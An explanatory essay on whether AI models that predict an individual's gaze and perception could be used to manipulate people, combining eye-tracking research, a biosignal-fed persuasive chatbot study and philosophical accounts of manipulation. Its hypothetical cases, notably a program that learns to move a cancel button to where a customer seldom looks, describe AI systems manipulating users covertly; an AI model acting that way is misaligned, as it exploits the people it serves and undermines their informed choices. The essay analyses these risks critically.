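# Manipulation risk when AI models predict individual attention and perception

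## What it means to predict one person's attention and perception

Attention models are computer programs that estimate where people will look. Related programs estimate how a brain will respond to a video or, in narrow laboratory tasks, how a particular person will interpret an ambiguous picture. Vision scientists were publishing attention models by the late 1990s, and some recent ones adapt the large neural networks that let chatbots interpret images. Interface designers, makers of assistive technology and clinicians who screen for neurological conditions have uses for them. The models also raise a worry about manipulation, because a seller who can predict how someone will respond to a screen might arrange it to get the response the seller wants. The seller might do this by bypassing the person's rational agency, which means changing what the person believes or does without engaging their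 capacity to weigh reasons.

Three claims are easily confused: that a model can predict a person's response, that somebody can use the prediction to change the response, and that changing it in this way is manipulation. Manipulation here means influence that is wrongful because of how it works on a person's decision-making, though philosophers disagree about what makes it wrongful. The claim about prediction is the easiest to test, but a good prediction score doesn't show that anyone can change the response or that doing so would be wrong.

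### Attention, gaze and perception

Attention is the selection of some information for further processing. According to Wu (2024) in *Attention*, people attend to a thing in order to respond to it, whether by reaching for it, remembering it or thinking about it. They can direct their attention on purpose, as when they search a crowd for a friend. Something can also capture their attention, as when they hear their own name in a conversation they were ignoring.

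Gaze, the direction of the eyes, is a measurable but imperfect sign of attention. When a person looks at a page, their eyes jump, pause and jump again. During each pause, called a fixation, one small spot of the page falls on the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. *Low-Cost Eye-Tracking Fixation Analysis for Driver Monitoring Systems* reports that fixations last 200 to 400 milliseconds on average and take up about 90% of viewing time. The ordered sequence of one person's fixations is called a scanpath. Most of it is automatic. Wu observes that people are unaware of most of their eye movements and could only guess at the last three they made. A gaze recording therefore contains information that the person did not choose to give and could not check from memory.

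People can also attend to one place while looking at another. In *Imaging the spatiotemporal dynamics of covert attention with a pupillometric probing paradigm*, Naber, Savva and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to keep their eyes on the centre of a screen while shifting their attention from a cue on one side to a target elsewhere. The researchers flashed a probe at varying places and times and measured how far the pupil shrank, since pupils constrict more when a flash falls where attention is. Judging by the pupil responses, attention left the cue after roughly 120 milliseconds and reached the target at about 280, while the eyes moved less than 0.3 degrees. The shift was visible only after averaging over many trials and volunteers, so the method is far from being able to track one person's hidden attention in real time.

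People can also look directly at something without noticing it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The final set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists missed it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of them had looked straight at it.

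People who say they noticed nothing unusual can still have some information about what they were shown. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five online experiments with 25,000 people in total. In the first, a red line appeared unexpectedly during another task, and 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked which side the line had been on, 63.6% of that group chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. One explanation the researchers favour is that some of these people saw the line faintly but answered no out of caution. If so, the result does not support the idea that wholly unseen images can steer people. The experiments also did not test whether the line affected people's choices.

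Perception is how things appear to the person looking, and it differs between people. *Exploring the Determinants of Color Perception Using #Thedress and Its Variants* (Aston, Denisova and colleagues, 2020) discusses a photograph of a dress that different viewers reported as having widely different colours. Perception can also differ from belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, and Scientific American notes that knowing their true length does not weaken the effect. Changing how a product looks to a shopper therefore does not by itself change what the shopper thinks of it.

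Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, found a similar gap between gaze and judgement. Fifty-nine people looked at photographs and said whether AI had altered them, while webcams estimated their gaze. How much gaze an edit drew depended mainly on its size, but whether people then judged the picture correctly depended mostly on how plausible the edit was. For example, a toaster in place of a dog is easier to call fake than a cat in its place. Deng also trained a model to generate scanpaths. It predicted how much gaze an edit would draw quite well, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.82 (1 would be perfect agreement). It was worse at predicting how often people looked at an edit and still missed it, with a correlation of 0.52 to 0.55, compared with 0.48 for a simple formula using only the edit's size and plausibility.

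### Population models and individual models

A population model predicts the response of a typical person. Its output is often a saliency map, which gives the predicted likelihood that a viewer will look at each point of an image. Developers fit an individual model to one person's data to predict that person's responses. *Through Their Eyes* (2026) gives an example, FixATE, which tunes a model to a single user's fixations while browsing. In one session, the untuned model's predictions were concentrated on the upper left of the page. After tuning, they shifted towards the several slots that this user had looked at. The paper presents this session as a success case, so it is little evidence of how often the tuning works.

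The gain from individual modelling is the accuracy or influence that an individual model adds over a population model on the same task. To measure it, researchers have to test both models on the same new responses from the same people. The population model also has to be a good one, because a weak baseline makes any personal data look valuable.

Agrawal, Bethge and Kümmerer (2026), in *DeepGaze3.5-VL*, come close to an ideal version of this test. Their model predicts each fixation from the picture and the fixations before it. During training they attached an anonymous identifier for the viewer to each scanpath, and replaced the identifier with an "unknown" tag a tenth of the time. They could then run one and the same model with and without knowledge of who was looking. For each fixation the gain is

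log₂ *p*(fixation | picture, path so far, viewer) − log₂ *p*(fixation | picture, path so far),

where *p* is the probability the model had assigned to the spot where the eye actually landed. The average came to 0.09 bits. Since 2 to the power 0.09 is about 1.06, knowing the viewer raised the probability on the right spot by some 6%. That was around 5% of the model's total advantage over a baseline that reflects only the habit of looking near the middle of a picture. The viewer's identity mattered most for scenes with several plausible places to look and least where a single object dominated.

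The figure is small because people look at much the same things. In *Detection, Inspection, Return*, maps of where viewers fixated shared 86 to 94% of their variance across observers, depending on the type of fixation. But individuals also have stable habits. Kollenda, Reher and de Haas (2025), in *Individual gaze predicts individual scene descriptions*, showed people 100 scenes for three seconds each and asked them to describe each one briefly. Some viewers spent more than four times as much of their looking time on text as others did, and those who looked at text more also mentioned it more. Using gaze on half of the scenes, the researchers could identify which of two people had described the other half with 78% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Linka and de Haas (2020), in *OSIEshort*, needed only about 40 to 100 images to measure such habits.

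I see no conflict between these results.

A habit that changes only a few fixations in any one picture adds up, over a hundred pictures, to a pattern that distinguishes one person from another. A system might therefore recognise someone's viewing habits reliably but be little better at predicting their next glance. Average accuracy also doesn't show how predictability varies between people. In eye-camera data from Quest Pro headsets, *Gaze Prediction as Time-Series Forecasting for Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) found that some people's fixations were consistently easier to predict than others'.

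Personal data includes a person's recent behaviour as well as any stored profile. A population model can use what a stranger has done in the last few seconds without being fitted to that stranger. When Agrawal and colleagues gave a model the picture but no real viewing history, its predictions started well but had lost nearly all their value by the twelfth fixation. A model that received the viewer's own path so far stayed about as accurate throughout. Recent behaviour can therefore be much more useful than identity for predicting the next glance, and a promise to keep no profiles would not prevent its use.

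### Where the data come from

Cameras inside a headset film the eyes at close range and can follow single fixations. Webcams reach far more people but are less precise. In Deng's study, 12.4% of the gaze samples landed outside the picture. Recording scrolling and pausing requires no camera, since an app can log which item was on the screen and for how long. This log narrows down what a person could have looked at, but doesn't show where their eyes went.

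Watches and headsets can measure pulse and pupil size. The headset used in *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported heart rate once a second and pupil diameter 120 times a second. Both change with arousal, but exercise also affects heart rate and light also affects pupil size, so neither one identifies an emotion. Brain activity is harder to record. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and MRI requires the person to be in a laboratory or clinic. *EEGaze* (2026) uses EEG to refine saliency maps in visual search. Scans can still matter outside the laboratory because researchers use them to train brain-encoding models, which predict the brain activity that a picture, sound, video or text will evoke.

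### Four steps from a glance to a changed choice

A hypothetical shopper is browsing a virtual store in a headset, and her gaze lingers on the price of a coat. A moment later, the page hides the cheaper coats and replaces the full price with a monthly instalment. To manipulate her this way, the store's software would have to sense or infer her state, predict her response, choose or generate something to show her, and thereby change what she believes or buys.

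The headset's maker can test how accurately it tracks where the shopper is looking by asking people to look at known points and measuring the error. Inferring why she is looking is much harder. *An eye tracking study of the application of gestalt theory in photography* points out that a long fixation may reflect mental effort, personal preference or simply a complicated display. The shopper may want the coat, resent the price or be converting it into another currency. Abdrabou, Ozdel and colleagues (2025), in *From Gaze to Data*, note that gaze patterns can give insight into mental load, emotional state and personality. But evidence that the store had interpreted her gaze correctly would need an independent check, such as her own report at that moment, and would have to come from people whose data the developers had not used in training.

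Software may correctly infer that she finds the coat expensive and still be unable to predict whether she will leave, keep browsing or accept instalments. To test whether it can, researchers need to record its predictions in advance and score them against what shoppers then do. Modelling her individually helps only to the extent that it predicts her behaviour better than a population model does. If most people who stare at a price leave the page, a population model will predict her departure about as well as a model of her in particular.

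Choosing what to show her requires still more evidence, because a forecast of what she will do on the present page does not reveal which other page would change that. The evidence should show that the software's output depends on the prediction, and that the new page has the intended effect on her attention or mood. Wei and colleagues tested the first of these in a pilot for their study of a persuasive chatbot. When the chatbot received both body signals and an instruction to use them, judges saw emotional adaptation in its replies in 251 of 252 judgements. The count was 38 with the instruction alone and 7 with the signals alone. So the signals altered the replies, but nobody checked whether the chatbot had inferred the right emotion, and Wei and colleagues say they did not establish this.

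Only an experiment with a comparison group can show whether changing the page affected her choice, since she might have bought the coat anyway. A fair test would randomly assign shoppers to one of four pages: one that stays fixed, one that rearranges itself regardless of their gaze, one that a population model arranges and one that an individual model arranges. The difference in purchases between the last two would show how much influence individual modelling adds. Ratings of how persuasive the page seemed would be a poor substitute for purchases, since people can find a pitch impressive and ignore it.

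The main experiment by Wei and colleagues shows how an effect on attitudes can appear while the earlier steps remain uncertain. Twenty-four people each held four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. Attitudes moved towards the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 conversations in which it received pulse and pupil data, and in 12 of 46 in which it did not. But in the conversations without data, the researchers had also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt to it. The chatbot's manner also differed. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark when it had the data, against 92% when it did not. Perhaps people yielded to a more assertive style, and the pulse readings gave the chatbot no accurate information about them. Giving the chatbot another person's readings, with the same instruction, would help separate these explanations.

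The same doubt applies to the store. A rearranged page could sell more coats because hiding the cheaper ones works on nearly everybody, without any help from the eye camera. This would still influence the shopper, possibly wrongfully, but it would not show that predicting her attention gave the store any special power over her. And software that predicted her perfectly might respond to her hesitation by putting the returns policy beside the price, which would give her another reason to consider.

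## Philosophical accounts of when influence becomes manipulation

A store may use a prediction about a hesitant shopper to influence her, either by hiding its cheaper coats or by showing her its returns policy. Many people would object to hiding the coats, but few would object to showing the policy. Philosophers disagree about what explains the difference. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence does not explain it, because we would still need to know which influences are wrongful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most philosophers prefer to identify manipulation by some other feature and then ask when it is wrong. Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry and revised it in 2026, defends one of the competing accounts.

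### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. It contrasts manipulation with persuasion, which offers a person arguments or incentives she can weigh, and with coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option. Unlike someone who hands over her wallet at gunpoint, a victim of manipulation does not know exactly why she acted, because the manipulator has changed her beliefs, desires, emotions or habits without her awareness, or has kept her from becoming aware by violating assumptions she can usually rely on.

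For Susser and colleagues, the manipulator must intend the influence to stay hidden, and the influence must work. An attempt that changes nothing is not manipulation, just as a lie that nobody believes deceives no one. Because outsiders can seldom establish whether an attempt worked, they also define a manipulative practice as a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Such practices typically target particular people and exploit weaknesses in how they decide, but only hiddenness is strictly necessary. They find targeted practices more worrying because they expect targeting to make them more effective. On this account, a store with only a population model could still manipulate its customers, and any effectiveness it gained by modelling individuals would make the manipulation worse.

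*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by the same researchers, defines online manipulation more narrowly, as covert influence that also targets and exploits vulnerabilities. The difference matters for influences that are hidden but helpful.

The law professor Cass Sunstein has objected that hiddenness is hard to define. If a government puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, since smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there and what they are meant to do. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to require the pictures, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, the influence would be hidden in the relevant sense.

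They test the account on someone who loves martinis but thinks she ought not to drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, they tempt her openly but do not manipulate her, even if she gives in. Suppose instead that she plans to spend the evening drinking, although she agrees that she should not. If other friends secretly arrange for her to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, and the articles lead her to decide not to drink, those friends have manipulated her. She thought the decision was her own and did not know that anyone was trying to influence it.

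The main objection to this account is that a lot of manipulation is obvious. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows what the teenager is doing, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows too. Susser and colleagues accept that such cases don't count as manipulation. In their view, if the parent can resist, the teenager has merely persuaded her with bad reasons, and if she cannot, the teenager has coerced her. This is consistent, but it is far from how people use the word "manipulation". The account is more convincing for attention models. People are unaware of most of their own eye movements, so they would struggle to notice someone using those movements to influence them. Susser and colleagues also observe that people rarely think about the digital devices they use, much as they look through a pair of glasses without noticing the lenses.

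### Too little reflection

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from covering a friend who recommends a restaurant in a cheerful voice. It also makes manipulation a matter of degree. Subliminal advertising would avoid deliberation altogether, while a mild case is telling people that a habit triples their risk of dying when the risk rises from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. Sunstein treats the standard as objective, so it depends on whether the influence engaged the person's deliberation enough, whatever she thinks.

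Sunstein counts influence as manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Susser and colleagues object that how much is sufficient is a question about values, which causes trouble when manipulation is justified. Sunstein allows that the police may manipulate a kidnapper to free a victim. But if they were right to do it, it seems that they engaged the kidnapper's deliberation as much as they ought to have, and so did not manipulate him. Sunstein's paper contains a reply, that "sufficiently" refers to the amount of reflection and not to whether the influence is justified. This removes the contradiction but still gives no way to measure the amount.

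The philosopher Anne Barnhill raised another difficulty and developed it in a commentary on Sunstein's paper (Barnhill 2016). Some responses, such as finding a dish appetising, are properly automatic. Altering them with pictures or associations could be manipulation even though nobody ought to have been deliberating. Sunstein concedes in a footnote that his definition may not cover these cases. Glances are mostly automatic too, and nobody expects a shopper to deliberate about where to look. To apply Sunstein's test to an attention model, one has to examine the decision that depends on the glance.

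Sunstein has since changed the wording, and *Defining Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. In his book *Manipulation*, from the same year, he doubts that any single definition will cover everything.

### Trickery and mistakes

According to Noggle's account, first published in 1996, manipulating someone means trying to make her mental states fall short of certain norms. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and a person should not give too much attention to something with little relevance to the choice she is making. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by planting false beliefs and groundless jealousy. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls Noggle's account the most influential one, though he rejects it.

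Philosophers who think manipulation involves inducing faulty mental states disagree about whose norms determine what counts as faulty. For Noggle, the manipulator must be trying to induce a state that he himself regards as faulty, while Barnhill appeals to standards that hold whatever the manipulator thinks. A salesman might sincerely believe that paint colour is the most important thing about a car and keep directing buyers' attention to it. On Noggle's account he is giving poor advice in good faith, but on an objective account he may be manipulating them.

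Nagging is a problem for this account too, because a nagged parent need not believe anything false. Noggle's 2025 revision, the Mistake Account, extends it to choices that people make against their own better judgement. A parent who buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea has made a mistake, and the teenager caused it. Susser and colleagues would still object that the friends manipulated the reader of the calorie articles, even though the articles improved her decision. The example will not persuade someone who thinks the friends did nothing manipulative.

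### Carelessness

Michael Klenk focuses on the influencer's attitude rather than on what happens in the target's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a manipulator uses a method of influence without regard for whether it reveals reasons for the target to do, think or feel as the manipulator wishes. The manipulator need not hide anything or want the target to make a mistake. A marketing team that tries forty versions of a page and keeps the one that sells the most, without asking why it sells, fits this description well.

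The account easily counts nagging as manipulation, since a nagging teenager does not care whether the twentieth request contains a new reason. But it may be too broad. Someone who dresses up for a job interview rarely asks whether a suit gives the employer a reason to hire him, yet most people would hesitate to call dressing up manipulation.

### Does manipulation bypass rational agency?

People often say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this means that it produces behaviour without any deliberation, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people think. The encyclopedia entry points out that this definition is too narrow, because guilt trips, flattery and peer pressure can be manipulative yet still leave their target thinking about what to do. Counting any non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad, because that includes dressing well for an interview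 and graphic advertisements against texting while driving.

Moti Gorin argues that manipulators can influence people by engaging their reasoning. In one of his examples, a politician uses biblical references in his speeches so that religious voters will see him as one of them. This works only if the voters draw that inference and treat it as a reason to vote for him. Gorin therefore defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it bypasses the target's rationality. Massimo Renzo goes further and holds that manipulators exploit people's ability to act on reasons, so that they act wrongly or for the wrong reasons. Both definitions need an account of which reasons count, since what is best for a person can differ from what she has reason to do given her beliefs.

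The shopper in the virtual store shows how this might work with attention. She compares the monthly instalment with her salary, gets the arithmetic right and concludes that she can afford the coat. The store hasn't bypassed her ability to weigh reasons, but it has removed the cheaper coats from view, so she doesn't consider options that she should.

Philosophers who defend nudges raise a different challenge. A nudge, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria, changes how options appear and predictably alters what people choose, without forbidding anything or significantly changing the incentives. Critics say that nudges exploit fast, automatic biases and so avoid reflection. Neil Levy, in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), replies that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental processes whose function is to respond to such reasons. For instance, a default pension plan can serve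 as a recommendation that it may be sensible to follow. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine also rejects the view, common among both supporters and critics of nudging, that the mind is divided between automatic biases and slow, conscious reflection.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that people can reason well when nudged. Many of the shortcuts that nudges rely on are good rules to reason with, and people can set them aside when they see a better way. But this makes another kind of manipulation possible, because designers can use people's good reasoning to serve their own ends. Levy's argument also depends on the cue being honest. If shoppers reasonably assume that the option at the top of a page suits most customers, but the seller put it there because it has the highest margin, they are reasoning well from a false premise that the seller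 gave them.

Whether influence bypasses deliberation is therefore a poor test of manipulation. People whose gaze was steered by software could still have been manipulated even if an experiment showed that they thought carefully afterwards. People can also react without thinking, as a driver does to a horn, without being manipulated.

### Directing attention

Steering a person's attention does not fit easily into arguments about whether manipulation bypasses reasoning. It affects which reasons she considers before she weighs them, and she may then weigh them well. Sebastian Watzl has argued that attention is important enough to need its own ethics, alongside the ethics of belief and action.

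Any ethics of directing attention has to allow for the fact that nobody can avoid doing it. A surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate of an operation has to mention one of them first, and a web designer has to put something at the top of the page. Noggle observes in *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018) that some nudges improve the information people have, while others influence them without doing so. Moving a line of text to where a reader will look adds no information to the page, but it can be the most useful thing a designer does for her.

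Defenders of nudging sometimes argue that, since options must be arranged somehow, arranging them deliberately cannot be manipulative. The encyclopedia entry gives a counterexample in which a man travelling to a job interview in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into other passengers. This does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Douglas considers a related defence, that nudges merely replace existing influences with similar ones. He argues that if this makes typical nudges innocuous, it would also make innocuous a neurochemical intervention that most people would consider wrong.

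Better predictions further weaken the defence that every page must have some layout. A designer who knows nothing about a user's gaze may put the cancel button in a bad place by accident, but a designer with an accurate model of where she will look knows in advance whether she is likely to find it. That designer can no longer say that the layout's effect on her was an unavoidable side effect of having one.

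Noggle's norm is that attention should go to what is relevant to the choice, which offers a way to separate good direction of attention from bad. Even true statements can violate it. In Sunstein's example, a property company encourages tenants to look only at the monthly rent, even though electricity, water and repairs will cost them a great deal. He makes a similar point about compulsory labels on genetically modified food. Opponents can plausibly call these labels manipulative if they make a feature seem more important than it is, while supporters may reply that many shoppers do care about it. A gaze model cannot resolve this dispute about relevance, because predicting where a person will look does not establish what she has reason to look at.

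### Three test cases

Three hypothetical products show how the accounts differ. A car predicts where its driver will look next and displays an ice warning on that part of the windscreen. A subscription service predicts where a customer will look when she wants to leave, and puts the cancel button somewhere else. A shopping app infers from a user's eyes that she is tired and picks that moment to show her an argument for buying a warranty, in which every statement is true. Suppose the driver slows down, the customer keeps paying and the user buys the warranty. The accounts imply the following verdicts on whether each case is manipulation.

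| Account | Warning label | Cancel button | Timed argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No, if the driver recognises it as a warning | Yes, unless she realises what the service is doing | Yes, unless she knows about the timing |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | No | Yes | Probably, and more so the more tired she is |
| Trickery and mistakes (Noggle) | No | Yes | Only if the app is trying to induce a mistake |
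| Carelessness (Klenk) | Depends on why the designers chose the spot | Yes | Yes, if they chose the moment only because it sells |
| Literal bypassing | No | No, since she searches and decides to give up | No, since she still considers the argument |

The warning label does not seem manipulative on Sunstein's or Noggle's account. Sunstein says that a passenger who warns a driver of an imminent crash is not manipulating him, and the label satisfies Noggle's norm of relevance because ice matters to someone who is driving. Susser and colleagues still have to explain how the label differs from the calorie articles, which were also true, helpful and placed where the reader would see them. The best answer seems to be that a driver who sees a warning knows that something is trying to make her slow down, whereas the reader thought she had come across the articles by chance. If so, a car that drew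 the driver's eyes to the ice with a change in brightness too faint for her to notice might be manipulating her while keeping her just as safe. The narrower definition in Susser and colleagues' companion paper could avoid this result, since it is not obvious that the car would be exploiting a vulnerability.

Klenk's account divides the case differently, according to why the engineers chose the label's position. If they chose it so that the driver would learn about the ice, they did not manipulate her. If they kept whichever position produced the hardest braking, and did not care whether she understood why, they were careless in his sense, even if the two labels looked identical. The account is therefore better suited to judging engineers than labels.

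Most of the accounts condemn hiding the cancel button. Designers call such interfaces dark patterns, and an essay in The Guardian lists hard-to-cancel subscriptions among manipulators' devices. But the hidden-influence account does not cover a customer who guesses that the service has hidden the button and spends ten minutes looking for it, because the influence is no longer hidden. Susser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Uber's ride-hailing app, which lined up a driver's next trip before the current one had ended. Drivers could see what was happening, so the practice was not clearly manipulative, though it might be objectionable on other grounds.

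When a service makes the cancel button hard to notice for a customer who has already decided to cancel, it gets in her way without changing her mind. Some philosophers distinguish between working on a person's psychology and rearranging her situation, and Claudia Mills prefers to reserve the word "manipulation" for a subset of the psychological cases. This case does not fit neatly into either category. The button is on the page and works, so the service has not removed an option in the ordinary sense. The customer does not use it because the page is laid out so that someone with her viewing habits is likely to miss it.

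The accounts disagree most about the timed argument. If the warranty is good value and the user would have bought it after a night's sleep, it is hard to find the faulty mental state that Noggle's account requires. A version of the trickery account could draw on Michael Cholbi's suggestion that manipulators wear down people's resistance to temptation, leading them to form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. But applying that version here would require evidence that the user would have refused when rested.

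On Susser and colleagues' account, the warranty's value does not matter, because the app has concealed why it presented the argument when it did. They discuss a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could identify when teenagers felt insecure, information advertisers might use to time their ads. They call this practice manipulative beyond any doubt, but note that Facebook denied engaging in it. They do not consider it manipulative for Uber to send messages urging drivers to keep working, but say it could become so if Uber secretly timed the messages to when drivers' bills were due.

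If the app tells the user, "We are showing you this because you seem tired," the influence is no longer hidden. Sunstein could still object that she is too tired to deliberate, and Klenk could object that the designers chose the moment for reasons unrelated to informing her. A rule requiring disclosure would therefore satisfy only one of these accounts. Sunstein holds that individual consent can justify manipulation but transparency cannot. A driver who switches on gaze-based warnings has given something like consent, but few people would knowingly switch on a feature that sells to them when they are exhausted.

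### When manipulation is wrong

Showing that something is manipulation does not show that it is wrong on balance. A common view is that manipulation is presumptively wrong, meaning there is normally a moral reason against it that stronger reasons can outweigh. Sunstein thinks manipulation is most objectionable when the manipulator is self-interested and succeeds in bypassing the other person's deliberation. The subscription service meets both conditions. A car that directed its driver's eyes without her noticing would be doing so for her benefit, and most people would probably care more about avoiding the ice than about the secrecy.

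Harm explains only part of what is wrong with manipulation if, as many philosophers believe, manipulating people for their own good is also objectionable. Susser and colleagues appeal instead to autonomy, arguing that hidden influence deprives people of authorship over their own decisions. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock reply that a person can be the target of manipulation and remain fully autonomous. They argue that researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. This correction is useful because it means that showing a store used hidden influence would not be enough to show that its customers had lost control of their choices.

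Other philosophers think manipulation is wrong because it treats a person as a device. Mills describes manipulators as interested in reasons only as "causal levers". On this view the timed argument is disrespectful even if the warranty is excellent, because the app chose the moment by predicting what would make the user comply. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is not wrong in itself, and that wrongful cases are wrong because they infringe some other right. In the cancel button case, one candidate is the customer's claim to stop paying for a service she no longer wants, but it is much harder to name a right that the app infringes by presenting a true argument at eleven at night.

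### Influence that nobody intended

Susser and colleagues and Sunstein both require a manipulator with intentions, which software may not have. Suppose a program at the subscription service tries different layouts on each customer and keeps the one that leads to the fewest cancellations. After a few weeks, one customer's button has moved to the part of the page where that customer seldom looks, though nobody at the service decided to hide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm of this kind and sets out several responses. One could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and conclude that the program manipulates nobody. Some philosophers say that technology can manipulate in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely like manipulation.

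In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find that possible definitions of manipulation depend on the notions of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They conclude that without an agreed definition or reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people even when their designers did not intend it.

Of the four, incentive is the easiest to see in the subscription program, which scores better whenever a customer fails to cancel, whatever the cause. But an incentive shows only that hiding the button would raise the score, and many programs never find everything that would raise theirs. One could test for something like intent by changing the customer's habits. If she starts looking at the bottom of the page and the program moves the button to the top, it is behaving as though it aimed to hide the button. If the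 button stays where it is, its position may have been an accident. Covertness is awkward to apply because a program with no concept of the customer's awareness cannot be trying to keep her unaware, even though that is the result. Measuring harm would require comparing what she paid with what she would have paid on an ordinary page.

Human cases also suggest that manipulation does not require conscious intent. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator may simply want to get his way and be reckless about how he does it. Kate Manne describes a woman whose lavish presents make the relatives who neglect her feel guilty. Manne thinks this can be manipulation even if the woman never consciously meant to manipulate them.

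Klenk's account extends most naturally to software, because a program that optimises for sales or fewer cancellations does so regardless of whether its methods reveal reasons. It is less clear that a program can be careless, since carelessness seems to require the ability to take care. The encyclopedia entry mentions that the fault could instead lie with designers who did not take enough care to prevent manipulative results. How much care is enough would then depend on what they could have foreseen. Designers who gave the program a record of each customer's gaze and rewarded it for every cancellation it prevented could have foreseen that it would put the cancel button where the customer was unlikely to look.

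## Tests of how well models predict where one person looks

### From saliency maps to scanpaths

To hide a cancel button from a particular customer, a program needs to predict where she will look. For many years the usual prediction was a saliency map, which leaves out the order in which people look at things and how long each fixation lasts. The same map could describe shoppers who read the discount before the full price and shoppers who read the full price first, and a seller might care a great deal about the difference. Early programs derived an order from the map by repeatedly choosing the most salient point and blocking out the area around it. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *EyeFormer* that this fixed rule cannot learn from recordings of how people look.

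Scanpath models predict the sequence of fixations. DeepGaze3.5-VL, which Agrawal and colleagues described in July 2026, is a vision-language model, the kind of network that lets a chatbot answer questions about a picture. The researchers divided each picture into a grid of 100 by 100 cells and wrote each fixation as a pair of two-digit numbers. They trained the model to continue the list of numbers, much as a chatbot continues a sentence. For each new fixation, the model gives every cell a probability. The researchers scored these probabilities in bits, as they did when measuring the value of knowing the viewer, but here the baseline was looking near the middle. On photographs that 15 people had viewed for three seconds each, the model gained 2.18 bits per fixation, so it typically gave the right cell about 4.5 times the baseline's probability. An older scanpath model, DeepGaze III, gained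 1.49 bits, or about 2.8 times the baseline's probability, even after the researchers had fitted it with a newer image-recognition network.

Gaze prediction may keep improving as general vision-language models improve, without much effort from vision scientists. Agrawal and colleagues tuned nine vision-language models from four families to predict scanpaths. Models that did better on a general test of image understanding also tended to predict gaze better, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

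Knowing a viewer's goal can improve predictions much more than knowing her identity. On one set of photographs, a version of DeepGaze3.5-VL gained 2.15 bits when people looked freely, and another version gained 3.27 bits when people searched for a named object and the model was given that object as input. Nearly all of the difference came from pictures that contained the object, where the gain was 4.23 bits, compared with 2.29 when the object was missing. The comparison is rough because the two versions were trained on separate recordings, but the difference is far larger than the 0.09 bits that the same researchers gained by giving a model the viewer's identity. An online shop often knows a customer's goal without knowing anything else about her, because she has typed it into the search box.

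### Scoring a prediction

A common score for saliency maps is normalized scanpath saliency (NSS), one of several that Chen, Jiang and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Average*, use. It is the mean z-score of the map at the points where a person fixated:

NSS = (1/*N*) Σ (*S*(*xᵢ*) − *μ*) / *σ*.

Here *N* is the number of fixations, *S*(*xᵢ*) is the map's value at fixation *i*, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the whole map. Suppose a web page has five areas of equal size, and a model assigns a value of 6 to the product photo and 1 to each of the other four areas. The mean and standard deviation are both 2, so the photo has a z-score of 2 and every other area has −0.5. If a shopper fixates on the photo three times and the price once, the map's score is (2 + 2 + 2 − 0.5) / 4, or about 1.4. If the shopper looked at all five areas equally often, the score would be 0.

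Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) is the same whether a shopper looks at the price first or last, so it cannot test whether a model predicts the order correctly. Other scores compare whole scanpaths, the sequences of places a person looks. One method gives each region of a picture a letter, turns each path into a string of letters, and counts the edits needed to turn the predicted string into the real one.

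These scores depend on seemingly minor choices. Agrawal and colleagues compared DeepGaze3.5-VL with another model, GazeXplain, on searches where the object was present. GazeXplain did better when they assigned letters by a fixed grid (an average of 1.98 edits against 2.21), but DeepGaze3.5-VL did better when they assigned letters by clusters of fixations (1.67 against 2.10). They also object that such scores favour a model that produces one average-looking path over a model that represents how much people vary. Small differences on a single scanpath score are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

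### The limit on predicting a typical viewer

A population model makes the same prediction for everybody, so differences between viewers limit its accuracy. If a second shopper fixates the photo once and the text three times, the map in the example scores only about 0.1 for her. Raising the map's value for the text would improve her score but lower the first shopper's. Agrawal and colleagues found this kind of compromise in one photograph. Their model spread its probability over regions that two different people preferred when it wasn't given the viewer's identity, but when it was, it increasingly concentrated its probability on that person's regions as viewing went on.

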